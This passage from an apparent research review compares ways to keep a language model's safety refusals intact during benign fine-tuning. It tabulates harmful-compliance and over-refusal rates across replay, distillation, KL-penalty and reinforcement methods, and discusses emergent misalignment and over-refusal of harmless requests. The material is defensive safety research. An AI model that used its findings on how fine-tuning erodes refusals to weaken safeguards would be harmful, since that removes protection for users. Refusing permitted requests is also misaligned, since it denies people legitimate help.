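Guo and colleagues trained each model for five passes over Alpaca examples, updating either all the weights or a rank-32 LoRA, and averaged the results of two runs. They used the stock chat models and safer versions of them, which they made by training the stock models on 256 or about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The safer versions all had a harmful compliance rate of zero before the Alpaca training.

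| Starting model | Method | MMLU: before, after 100, after 5,000 examples | Harmful compliance (%): before, after 100, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stock | Full | 68.6, 55.0, 28.0 | 6.2, 75.4, 71.2 |
| Llama, stock | LoRA | 68.6, 68.2, 65.3 | 6.2, 2.4, 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | LoRA | 66.5, 67.5, 64.5 | 0, 24.5, 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | LoRA | 63.1, 65.3, 63.2 | 0, 11.0, 31.2 |
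| Qwen, stock | Full | 74.3, 69.7, 50.6 | 7.3, 63.6, 57.9 |
| Qwen, stock | LoRA | 74.3, 74.2, 71.7 | 7.3, 4.5, 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | LoRA | 74.0, 74.1, 71.6 | 0, 0.1, 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | LoRA | 73.7, 73.8, 70.5 | 0, 2.5, 16.7 |

Full fine-tuning of Llama doesn't help answer the question, because it destroyed general capability too. The model scored 28.0 on MMLU after 5,000 examples, and guessing scores about 25 because each question has four options. It had lost almost a third of its margin over guessing after only 100 examples, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the damage to general utility as mild. Qwen is a better case, because it lost less than five MMLU points after 100 examples while its harmful compliance rate rose to 63.6%.

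Capability and refusal diverge much more clearly with LoRA. After 5,000 examples, stock Llama had lost 3.3 MMLU points and answered 44.8% of harmful requests. The version trained on 10,000 extra refusals ended 0.1 MMLU points above where it started and improved slightly on the two other broad tests, yet its harmful compliance rose from zero to 31.2%, which the three capability tests alone would not have revealed. The extra safety training had lowered this model's MMLU score by more than five points, so the later fine-tuning may have restored some ability while it damaged refusal.

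Stock Qwen hardly changed under LoRA, rising from 7.3% to 9.1%, or about six more harmful answers to 330 requests. But the two Qwen versions with extra refusals went from zero to 21.2% and 16.7%, so the stock result doesn't show that Qwen models in general are robust. Refusals taught in a short final stage may be easier to remove than those the developer built in. The Llama results only partly fit this explanation, because the version with 256 extra refusals ended up worse than the stock model but the version with 10,000 ended up better.

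The fragility also does not depend on teaching refusals by supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also used preference pairs to train a Llama base model to refuse. Its harmful compliance rose from zero to 67.0% after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

They tried one other remedy, sharpness-aware training, which steers the optimiser towards weights where small changes barely affect the loss. It did little for stock Llama, leaving harmful compliance at 63.3% after 100 examples and 68.5% after 5,000. Qwen's harmful compliance was lower after 100 examples, at 32.7%, but reached 60.3% after 5,000.

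The table should be used cautiously to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, because their training setups differed. LoRA ran at four times the learning rate and with larger batches, so it made about 780 updates for 5,000 examples, compared with 1,250 for full fine-tuning. The study also has no measure of how well each model learned from Alpaca, so some of LoRA's apparent protection might be due to slower learning. The gap between MMLU and refusal within the LoRA runs doesn't depend on comparing the two methods.

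### Can a model keep refusing without seeing any refusals?

Alssum and colleagues started from base models, which have no safety training, and taught them to refuse using 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 similar-looking but harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned these models on 5,000 grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film reviews to label as positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 Python tasks. Every run used LoRA at rank 8, including those listed below as having no regulariser. The harmful compliance figures are averages over three sets of requests.

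| Method on Llama-2-7B | Maths: harmful compliance / task score (%) | Reviews: harmful compliance / task score (%) | Code: harmful compliance / task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Model merging | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Gradient projection with stored refusals | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
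| Refusal replay with an unlearning step | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| Logit distillation on stored refusals | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

How much refusal survives depends heavily on the fine-tuning task. Without a regulariser, fine-tuning on film-review labelling did little damage to refusal, but fine-tuning on maths left the model answering two thirds of harmful requests. LoRA alone therefore does not reliably protect refusal here either.

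EWC did surprisingly badly on maths, given that its penalty held in place the weights that mattered for the safety training. On code it brought harmful compliance down to 8.7%, but the model learned much less, solving about 14 of 164 test problems compared with 34 without a regulariser. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' penalty treats each weight separately, so it barely penalises moving many individually unimportant weights together. That might explain the poor maths result, although a badly chosen penalty strength could also have caused it.

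The merging method, MagMax, works after training. For each weight, it compares the change made by safety training with the change made by the full sequence of training, keeps the larger one, and scales the result. The merged models also complied with harmful requests more often than the LwF models did on every task, and their task scores were usually lower.

A model trained on maths problems with LwF still refused nearly all harmful requests, even though LwF's penalty covers only the user's own task data. This result is the main counterexample to the claim that protecting refusal requires refusal examples.

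This doesn't contradict the theory. LwF may protect refusal indirectly, by limiting the general changes through which training on a maths dataset weakens refusal. Holding $a$ in place restrained $b$ in a similar way in the two-weight model.

A duller possibility is that LwF protects refusal by slowing down learning. Its maths score was 4.4 points below that of the unregularised model. With 500 test problems, a gap of this size is only about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, so the true cost for Llama could be small. For Mistral-7B the cost is unmistakable: the maths score was 36.6% with LwF and 49.8% without it, a gap of more than four standard errors. Harmful compliance fell from 83.7% to 12.5%. Logit distillation on stored refusals reached 7.1% and kept the maths score at 48.2%. On Gemma-2B, LwF scored 28.2% on maths with 11.1% harmful compliance, against 30.4%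 and 78.8% without a regulariser. (The paper doesn't specify whether the Mistral and Gemma runs used clean data. By default, its experiments make a tenth of the data harmful.)

Alssum and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, which is to stop unregularised training early, or lower its learning rate, so that the model's maths score matches LwF's, and then compare harmful compliance. EWC's result on code suggests that reduced learning can't fully explain LwF's lower compliance, since the EWC model learned far less than the LwF model and still complied with harmful requests about twice as often.

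For maths and film reviews, LwF's published harmful compliance and task scores are, oddly, identical to the decimal place on clean data and on data that is one-tenth harmful. The unregularised model's harmful compliance on film reviews rose from 6.2% to 78.3% between the same two conditions. LwF may have been that stable, but a copying error is also possible. Another table in the paper gives harmful compliance of 2.8% for the clean maths run, which supports the main finding. LwF protected less well when a fifth of the data was harmful, with harmful compliance jumping to 55.6%.

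However, LwF caused little over-refusal. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, the LwF model refused 3.0% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 14.4% for logit distillation and 1.3% with no regulariser. Stored refusals gave lower harmful compliance on clean data and better task scores on Mistral, but led to noticeably more refusals of harmless requests. The store can be small. In the same maths setting, reducing it from 250 examples to 50 raised harmful compliance only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

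The gradient projection method, A-GEM, bears on a claim by Springer and colleagues that projecting updates away from sensitive directions can give only temporary protection. At each step, A-GEM compares the task gradient $g$ with the gradient $s$ on stored refusals. If they conflict, so that $g^\top s<0$, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g\leftarrow g-\frac{g^\top s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s.$$

Because the method recalculates $s$ during training, it can track directions that rotate. Harmful compliance after clean fine-tuning never exceeded 1.6%, so the protection lasted on runs of this length.

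*LookAhead Tuning* (2025) is a possible second counterexample, and it uses no penalty. It copies the first few tokens of each training answer into the prompt, or adds a stock opening such as "Let's solve this problem." The model then has less to learn about how to begin an answer, and the opening words often determine whether a chat model refuses or complies. The paper reports safety close to that of the original model and task gains equal to those from ordinary fine-tuning. If so, a developer may be able to protect refusal by changing only the task data.

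Neither result shows that refusal survives *alongside general capability*. The LwF experiments include no MMLU score or similar measure, and a drop of 13 points on the task Mistral was learning is not promising.

### KL penalties on the task data

A KL penalty computed on the fine-tuning data is closely related to LwF. Elcock and colleagues added one to supervised fine-tuning on competition maths problems or programming exercises, both with written solutions. This data contained no harmful requests, so the penalty was not computed on any.

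The experiments measured refusal on 400 harmful requests, along with truthfulness, stereotyping, instruction-following and other behaviours. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, this gave 112 comparisons with the original models at each penalty strength. A statistical test with a margin of five percentage points classified each comparison as shifted, equivalent or indeterminate.

| KL coefficient | Shifted | Equivalent | Average change in either direction (points) |
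|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 33 | 4.68 |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 4.26 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 35 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 46 | 2.29 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, but it may not have halved the loss of refusal, because the average covers all the behaviours and counts improvements as change. In the unregularised runs across all four models, gains and losses were about equally common. Elcock and colleagues name safety among the areas that supervised fine-tuning affected most. They used MMLU to check for broad damage, but their summary of the KL runs covers only the alignment tests, so it doesn't show how much refusal survives at a given level of general capability.

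A small calculation suggests why the weaker penalties did so little. Suppose the training solutions always continue with a token to which the original model gives a probability of 1%, and let $p$ be the new model's probability for that token. If training can set $p$ freely, the loss at that position is

$$-\ln p+\kappa\left[p\ln\frac{p}{0.01}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.99}\right].$$

The value of $p$ that minimises this loss is almost exactly 1 for $\kappa=0.05$, 0.996 for $\kappa=0.1$ and 0.45 for $\kappa=0.5$. The two weaker penalties therefore let the model learn the new habit almost completely, and the strongest stops it about halfway. Real training rarely reaches these minima, but a penalty on the task data still restrains the behaviour that the task is supposed to change. A penalty on harmful requests wouldn't have this problem, because the user has no reason to want different answers to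 those requests.

Stopping training early is unlikely to be a good substitute. In Elcock and colleagues' checkpoints, the model had often changed substantially by the time it had learned the task. Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score, for example, had dropped 7.4 points by the first maths checkpoint and 11.8 by the last.

### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The same study compared supervised fine-tuning with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which needs no written solutions. For each problem, the model produces 16 attempts and a program marks them. Training then raises the probability of attempts that beat the group's average and lowers that of the others, in proportion to

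$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is the mark for attempt $i$. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. If all 16 get the same mark, the rewards give the model nothing to learn from.

| Training method | Equivalent to original | Shifted | Average change in either direction (points) |
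|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 32 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 4.96 |
| Reinforcement | 47 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 1.53 |

These figures average the maths and programming runs for four models and 15 measures. Reinforcement learning improved task performance while changing other behaviour less than a third as much. All three of its clear shifts occurred in Llama-3.1-8B. In one, the model became safer by refusing more harmful requests that came in a deceptive format. In another, it hallucinated much more.

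A plausible reason for the difference is that a written solution can contain words the model would almost never choose, and each such word produces a large gradient. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts, which mostly makes some of its existing ways of answering more common. It can solve more problems without adopting someone else's style.

However, the two methods also differed in learning rate and number of updates. For maths, reinforcement learning used a quarter of the learning rate of supervised training, and 150 updates instead of 351. For programming, it used half the learning rate and 200 updates instead of 420. Both Marek and colleagues and Qi and colleagues found that lower learning rates generally reduce forgetting. Each combination of model, method and dataset was also run only once. A better comparison would be to train on the model's own correct solutions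 with an ordinary supervised loss and the lower learning rate, with the gain on the task matched between methods.

The reinforcement runs also included a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.005. That is a tenth of the weakest supervised coefficient, although the two aren't directly comparable, because one penalty is weighed against a reward and the other against a log-probability. The penalty seems unlikely to explain most of the difference. Larger coefficients can hinder learning. When Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school maths by reinforcement, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty. With coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, it ended at 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%.

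Even if reinforcement learning protects refusal better, it is not an option for every task, because it needs a reliable automatic grader and a model that sometimes succeeds at the task. For example, a company that wants German news summaries in its house style may have neither.

### General replay against emergent misalignment

Few experiments add general data to fine-tuning and then measure a safety behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues did this for *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned on code with hidden security holes, or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked the model 24 open-ended questions and counted the coherent answers that a judge model scored as badly misaligned.

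This differs from lost refusal in two ways. The training data is harmful, so the fine-tuning is not benign, and the test questions are ordinary ones that a model should answer well rather than refuse. A model could recommend self-harm to someone asking about a dull weekend but still refuse to explain how to make a bomb, or it could be pleasant in every ordinary conversation but give the bomb instructions when asked.

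For general replay, Kaczér and colleagues added an amount of data equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data, made up of answers to harmless requests from WildGuardMix, a mainly synthetic safety dataset. They also tried selecting the examples by comparing how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned models predicted each answer, then picking the answers that the misaligned models predicted relatively poorly. Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, even though the requests were supposed to be harmless. In the final version, they removed any answer with words like "sorry" or "cannot" near the start.

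The table averages their Qwen2.5-7B results over the four harmful datasets. The last two columns come from separate runs on benign tasks: arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, and questions about texts in Faroese.

| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Incoherent answers (%) | Swapped arithmetic (%) | Faroese questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 18.8 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
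| KL penalty on the task data, coefficient 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Matching internal activations on the task data | 18.8 | 17.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| 5% general replay, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| 5% general replay, selected, refusals removed | 1.0 | 13.4 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

General replay reduced misalignment, even without refusals in the replayed data. Replaying selected data gave an average of 2.3% misaligned answers with refusals left in and 1.0% with them removed. These are single runs, and the keyword filter will have missed some refusals, but nothing here suggests that refusals caused the improvement. The amount of replay mattered more. Random replay equal to 1% of the fine-tuning data left 10.1% of answers misaligned, while replay equal to 50% left 0.4%.

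The replayed examples were sensible answers to ordinary requests, and the test was whether the model gave sensible answers to ordinary questions. The replay therefore covered the tested behaviour fairly directly, but it doesn't cover harmful requests in the same way. The result fits the view that replay protects behaviour similar to the replayed examples, but it doesn't show whether that protection would extend as far as refusal.

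The KL penalty worked about as well, but sometimes by preventing the model from learning the task. Without a regulariser, the model learned the swapped operators well enough to answer about a third of the problems, but with the penalty it learned almost nothing. When $+$ means $\times$, the original model may give the correct next token almost no probability. In the calculation above, a coefficient of 0.1 would limit a one-in-a-million token to a probability of about 68%, and a solution needs several such tokens in a row. Faroese is hard in a different way, and the penalty did no harm there. A provider that applied a KL penalty to every customer's data would probably satisfy most customers, but a few would be confused when their models failed to learn.

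The results for LDIFS, the activation-matching method, make LwF's success in the experiments of Alssum and colleagues more puzzling. Both methods penalise changes in internal activations on the task data, LwF at the last layer and LDIFS at every fifth layer. Yet LDIFS had almost no effect on misalignment at any of five strengths. Since it didn't slow learning either, the penalty was probably too weak to constrain the model. The type of failure could also explain the difference, because harmful training data pushes the model towards malicious answers in a way that maths problems don't. It is hard to know how widely LwF's result holds until someone tests both penalties on the same model and benign task.

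### What replay does to capability

Replay takes up training effort, so it can cost some of the new skill even when it protects an old one. Jung and colleagues compared it with a method that avoids replay by choosing the fine-tuning examples carefully. Their method starts from the change in weights that would best improve the new task within a limit on how far the model's outputs may drift on reference prompts:

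$$\Delta\theta\propto-(F_R+\alpha I)^{-1}g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss, $F_R$ is the Fisher information on the reference prompts and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that depends on the limit. With $\alpha=1$, the formula divides movement by 10 in a direction where $F_R$ is 9 and leaves it unchanged where $F_R$ is zero. The method then picks the training examples whose combined gradient is closest to this change.

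In the coding experiment, they trained OLMo-2-7B on a carefully selected 15% of a 20,000-example programming set and used StereoSet, a test of stereotyping, as the reference. For comparison, they selected data in other ways and added replay from StereoSet equal to 10% or 20% of the dataset. None of the replay runs matched the careful selection, which gave the largest gain in programming and the smallest drift on StereoSet. Adding a KL penalty to the other selection methods reduced drift but usually made programming performance worse.

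That is evidence that replay can be an inefficient way to protect a known behaviour. It is only weak evidence about whether general replay preserves general capability, because sentences about stereotypes are not broad training data and do not test knowledge.

A separate experiment used MMLU as the reference while training on general instructions. MMLU scores rose by 0.5 points with careful selection and fell by 0.8 with random selection, but the random runs varied by 1.4 points either way. The trade-off was clearer in the medical experiment, where careful selection limited the fall on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to 3.8 points instead of 6.9, but reduced the gain on medical questions from 3.3 points to 1.5.

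Protection sometimes carried over to behaviour outside the reference set. In the medical experiment, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, stayed above the original model's even when the reference set didn't include BBQ. Protection would have to carry over in a similar way for general data to preserve refusal. Jung and colleagues warn, however, that a reference set with gaps can lead a developer to underestimate drift. None of their reference sets contained harmful requests. Their method could include such requests without any written refusals, because it calculates the Fisher information using answers sampled from the original model.

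### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare equal amounts of general replay and refusal replay on the same model and task while measuring both general capability and refusal. Studies of refusal replay usually vary how the model uses the refusals, but not where the replay data comes from. For instance, all 500 examples that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replay come from one safety dataset, WildJailbreak.

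*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) reports the closest available experiment. It trained models on mixtures of general preference data and safety data, with proportions ranging from 0% to 100%. Harmful compliance rose with the share of general data in every combination tested. But this was safety training, and each general example replaced a safety example. General data would be expected to teach refusal poorly, but it could still help a model keep refusals it has already learned, by limiting unrelated changes to the weights.

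A useful experiment would compare three kinds of replay data, using 500 examples of one kind in each run: general instructions with every refusal removed, harmless look-alikes of harmful requests with helpful answers, and harmful requests with refusals. Only the look-alikes would test whether staying close to the original model on similar prompts is enough to preserve refusal. It would be enough if they protected refusal nearly as well as the refusals did. If they made the model more compliant, as purely helpful answers easily might, then the refusals themselves would be necessary. Each run would need an MMLU score, a harmful compliance rate and an over-refusal rate. It would also need a score on the new task, because a regulariser that stopped the model from learning anything would appear safe too.

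## Experiments that replay refusals

Researchers have tested refusal replay much more often than general replay. Models fine-tuned with refusal replay usually comply with few harmful requests, but it is harder to tell whether the original refusals survived or the model learned new ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado partly separated these possibilities by replaying the same prompts with two different losses.

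### The same prompts with two losses

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in sequence: Python code, German news summaries and science questions. For each task, they trained a rank-16 LoRA for three passes over 5,000 examples, then merged it into the model's weights before starting the next task.

At every stage they added the same 500 replay examples from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Of these, 350 were harmful prompts with refusals. The other 150 were harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into complying), with helpful answers. The full loss was

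$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta L_{\text{replay}}+\alpha L_{\text{distil}},$$

with each coefficient set to 0 or 1. Refusal replay ($\beta=1$) and logit distillation ($\alpha=1$) use the same stored answers. This *factorial* design gives four versions: one loss, the other, both or neither.

The table gives averages over three task orders. The 240 harmful requests come from HarmBench, and the two over-refusal tests are OR-Bench-hard and XSTest, which is easier.

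| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance (%) | Mistral: over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard / XSTest (%) | Llama: harmful compliance (%) | Llama: over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard / XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 / 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 / 4.8 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 / 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 / 3.5 |
| Refusal replay | 1.0 | 66.4 / 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 / 24.9 |
| Logit distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 / 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 / 4.5 |
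| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 / 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 / 10.5 |

Training on the tasks alone made both models more compliant with harmful and harmless requests. Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose by more than 30 points, but the model also stopped refusing most of the harmless OR-Bench-hard prompts, which made it more useful to someone with an innocent question about poisons, for example.

Refusal replay cut Mistral's harmful compliance from 52.1% to 1.0%. This drop can't be retention, because the original model complied with about half of these requests. Distillation left Mistral's rate at 46.7%, close to the original 52.1%. The study's clearest case of refusal surviving is distillation on Llama, where harmful compliance and both over-refusal rates ended within 2.5 points of their starting values. Similar rates could still hide a change in which requests the model refuses, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado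 have released the individual answers, so readers can check this.

### Why distillation keeps a model's faults

The difference between the losses is easiest to see at a single position in a stored answer. Let $h_v$ be the current model's logit for token $v$, $z_v$ the original model's logit, $p_v$ the current probability, $y$ the stored token and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The gradients are

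$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{replay}}}{\partial h_v}=p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=y],\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{distil}}}{\partial h_v}=\frac{2}{V}(h_v-z_v).$$

At the start of fine-tuning, $h=z$, so distillation has no effect until the task has moved the model, and then it pulls the model back. Refusal replay changes the model from the first step unless the model already gives the stored token a probability of 1. If the original model gave the first word of a refusal a probability of 60%, distillation would hold it at 60%, while replay would keep raising it towards 100%.

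For replay, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only harmful prompts that the original model already refused and harmless ones that it already answered. The replay set therefore contained none of Mistral's mistakes, which makes the result more surprising. Distillation still preserved those mistakes, presumably because holding the logits steady on 500 prompts also limited changes on other prompts. Refusal replay removed nearly all of them, so it must have strengthened a general tendency to refuse. That would also explain why over-refusal rose so much.

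*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an account of how refusals spread. To first order, one training step on a refusal $r$ to prompt $x$ changes the log-probability of the same refusal to another prompt $x'$ by

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(r\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(r\mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The more similar the two gradients, the more the refusal spreads. The paper measured a closely related similarity during safety training and found it particularly high between toxic prompts and harmless ones that merely seem toxic. Even for a normal prompt, the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

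How well distillation works therefore depends on the model it copies. Alssum and colleagues first trained their models to refuse, and distillation was the best method overall in their experiments. The factorial study instead used Mistral as released. Distillation is probably the better choice for a developer who is happy with the original model's refusals. Otherwise, the developer will need examples of better behaviour.

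### Combining the losses

Combining refusal replay with distillation reduced the over-refusal that replay caused, though on Mistral it also lost part of the safety gain. The effects of the two losses are not additive. Refusal replay lowered Mistral's harmful compliance by 68.6 points on its own but by only 39.6 points when distillation was already in use. This difference of 29.0 points is the *interaction*, which was 33.6 points on Llama.

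Much of this interaction arises because harmful compliance can't go below zero. Distillation had already brought Llama's down to 4.9%, so refusal replay could remove at most another 4.9 points. This limit alone forces an interaction of at least 32.2 points on Llama and 21.9 on Mistral. The over-refusal results are more informative because no such limit applies. On OR-Bench-hard, refusal replay raised Mistral's over-refusal by 62.5 points on its own and by 42.4 points when combined with distillation, so distillation seems to reduce the spread of refusals to harmless prompts.

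The study applied both losses to all 500 replay prompts. It might work better to use refusal replay on the harmful prompts and distillation on the harmless ones, where the developer usually wants to keep the original model's behaviour.

Adding replay examples also changes the batches and raises the number of updates per task from 936 to 1,032, which could affect refusal by itself. To test this, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran a matched control that kept the replay examples in the batches but switched off both replay losses. The control's harmful compliance was 71.2% on Mistral and 41.7% on Llama, close to the 69.6% and 38.3% from ordinary task training, so the extra updates can't explain why replay protects refusal.

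They also ran one task order on Gemma-2-9B, which already refused nearly all harmful requests. Its harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 15.4% with task training alone, stayed at 2.1% with distillation and fell to 1.2% with refusal replay. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose from 79.0% to 82.4% with distillation and to 91.6% with refusal replay. The pattern is the same, but harmful compliance started so low that it is hard to compare the losses on safety.

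### The last task matters

After task-only training, Mistral's harmful compliance ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% across the six possible task orders, and Llama's ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. The highest figures came from sequences that ended with science questions. Training Llama on those questions first raised its harmful compliance only from 5.8% to 10.4%, but the sequences that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average.

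Later training can undo some of the damage. In one sequence, Mistral's harmful compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the final stage, which was ordinary training on code. A test after one task could therefore greatly overstate or understate how safe a model will be after the next. The damage also occurs when the tasks don't vary. Training on three successive batches of code raised harmful compliance by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

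With both replay losses, harmful compliance ended below the original model's in every order, averaging 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama. This protection had almost no effect on performance on the new tasks. Mistral's code score rose from 9.8 to between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four versions, and its scores for summaries and science questions were also similar across versions. However, one version refused 4% of the OR-Bench-hard prompts and another refused 66%, a difference that can't be inferred from the task scores.

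### Having the model write its own safety data

The factorial study took its refusals from a public dataset, which may differ from the data originally used to train the model to refuse. Because that original data is seldom public, Fang and colleagues have the model generate a substitute, a technique called *generative replay*. Their method, GR-SAP, has five steps.

1. The model generates examples of requests it might have refused on 38 topics, such as cybercrime and copyright, with 512 attempts per topic.
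2. A filter removes requests that are unusually predictable or garbled, nearly identical to another, or off topic.
3. The model answers the remaining requests, and a classifier called WildGuard flags unsafe answers.
4. For each flagged answer, the researchers tell the model that the request is harmful and store the refusal it then gives.
5. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data. Up to half of them come from the flagged cases.

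Generating and filtering the data takes about 13 minutes on one GPU. Fang and colleagues tested four models on five tasks, including maths, medical questions and sentence completion. They also replayed two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, after removing answers labelled unsafe. The table gives harmful compliance averaged over four sets of requests. Results after fine-tuning are also averaged over the five tasks.

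| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | No replay (%) | Aegis (%) | BeaverTails (%) | GR-SAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 37.25 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

GR-SAP left every model safer than it was before fine-tuning. Like refusal replay on Mistral in the factorial study, it provided some new safety training as well as preserving existing safety.

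An experiment on Llama supports that reading. Replaying the model's own answers without filtering or revision gave a harmful compliance rate of 5.91%, barely better than no replay. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, still above the starting 3.73%. Replacing the unsafe answers with refusals lowered it to 0.58%, so nearly all the benefit came from that correction.

The weak result for the model's own answers is a little puzzling. By the reasoning behind Springer and colleagues' lemma, replaying answers sampled from the original model is roughly equivalent to a KL penalty on the synthetic requests, so it should keep the model close to its original behaviour. But one sampled answer carries much less information than a full set of logits, which may be why distillation did this better for Llama in the factorial study. The experiments also used different prompts, tasks and learning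 rates, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Fang and colleagues argue that their synthetic data can reliably replace the original alignment data. They could test this only on OLMo 2, where replaying the original data gave 0.60% harmful compliance and replaying GR-SAP's synthetic data gave 0.50%. This is encouraging, but harmful compliance rose only to 0.95% without replay, so there was little damage to prevent. The synthetic requests scored 0.455 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. That is higher than the public datasets' average of 0.293, but it seems inconsistent with the paper's description of the mismatch as minimal.

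Increasing the replay share didn't always help. On one set of requests, Llama's harmful compliance after maths training rose from 0.86% with 10% replay to 8.07% with 30%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much synthetic data adds noise. Corrected examples may also have run out. They typically make up less than a tenth of the synthetic data, so a larger replay share would have to draw mostly on the model's own answers.

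Two further problems may make the results look better than they are. The study used WildGuard both to choose which answers to correct and to score the final models, so the models may have learned WildGuard's particular judgements. The study also didn't measure over-refusal. In one answer that the paper presents as a failure, Llama agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Refusing such requests would lower the measured harm but make the model less useful to novelists.

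GR-SAP mostly preserved task accuracy, but not on Mistral. Mistral's average score on a pronoun-resolution test was 73.1% with GR-SAP and 82.4% without replay, although the GR-SAP runs varied widely.

### How many refusals, and which ones

The BeaverTails results show that safety data can make a model less safe. The "safe" answers in BeaverTails are often not refusals. In one example, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the answer complies, presenting this as a way to introduce a friend to a new snack. The answer may be harmless, but training on it teaches the model to comply with a request that sounds harmful.

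In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) separately tested four kinds of safety example: refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and safe, helpful answers to each kind of request. Adding 50 refusals of harmful requests to 20,000 Alpaca examples reduced harm most.

They also varied the number of safety examples. After training on Alpaca alone, Llama-2-7B complied with about 58% of a set of disguised harmful requests. Adding 50 randomly chosen safety examples reduced this to 50.7%, adding 250 reduced it to 14.4%, and adding 1,000 reduced it to 7.1%. Most of the gain had come by 250 examples, just over 1% of the data, and over-refusal increased as they added more. However, the main experiments seem to have used a base Llama-2 with no safety training, so they measure how many examples it takes to teach refusal during fine-tuning. Preserving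 refusal in a chat model could take fewer.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started from three chat models and asked which refusals are worth replaying. They first divided harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. All three models complied with fewer harmful requests after training on the requests they had answered than after training on those they had refused.

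DataRx turns this into a ranking. It takes the average internal activations for 100 refusals and for 100 harmful answers, and scores any request and answer by how much closer its activations are to the refusals. The value of a safety example $i$ is then

$$\text{value}_i=R(x_i,y_i^{\text{safe}})-R(x_i,y_i^{\text{model}}),$$

where $R$ is this refusal score averaged over all layers, $y_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the stored refusal and $y_i^{\text{model}}$ is the model's own answer. An example ranks highly if the stored answer is a clear refusal and the model's own answer isn't.

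Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows average harmful compliance. The "balanced refusals" method, from Pham and colleagues, chooses refusals evenly across types of harm.

| Model | No safety data (%) | BeaverTails: random / balanced refusals / DataRx (%) | Aegis: random / balanced refusals / DataRx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
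| Llama-3-8B | 20.24 | 59.23 / 27.89 / 13.70 | 7.50 / 6.04 / 4.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.06 | 50.08 / 22.65 / 12.29 | 13.77 / 5.65 / 4.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.75 | 88.31 / 71.72 / 62.43 | 37.77 / 32.90 / 29.96 |

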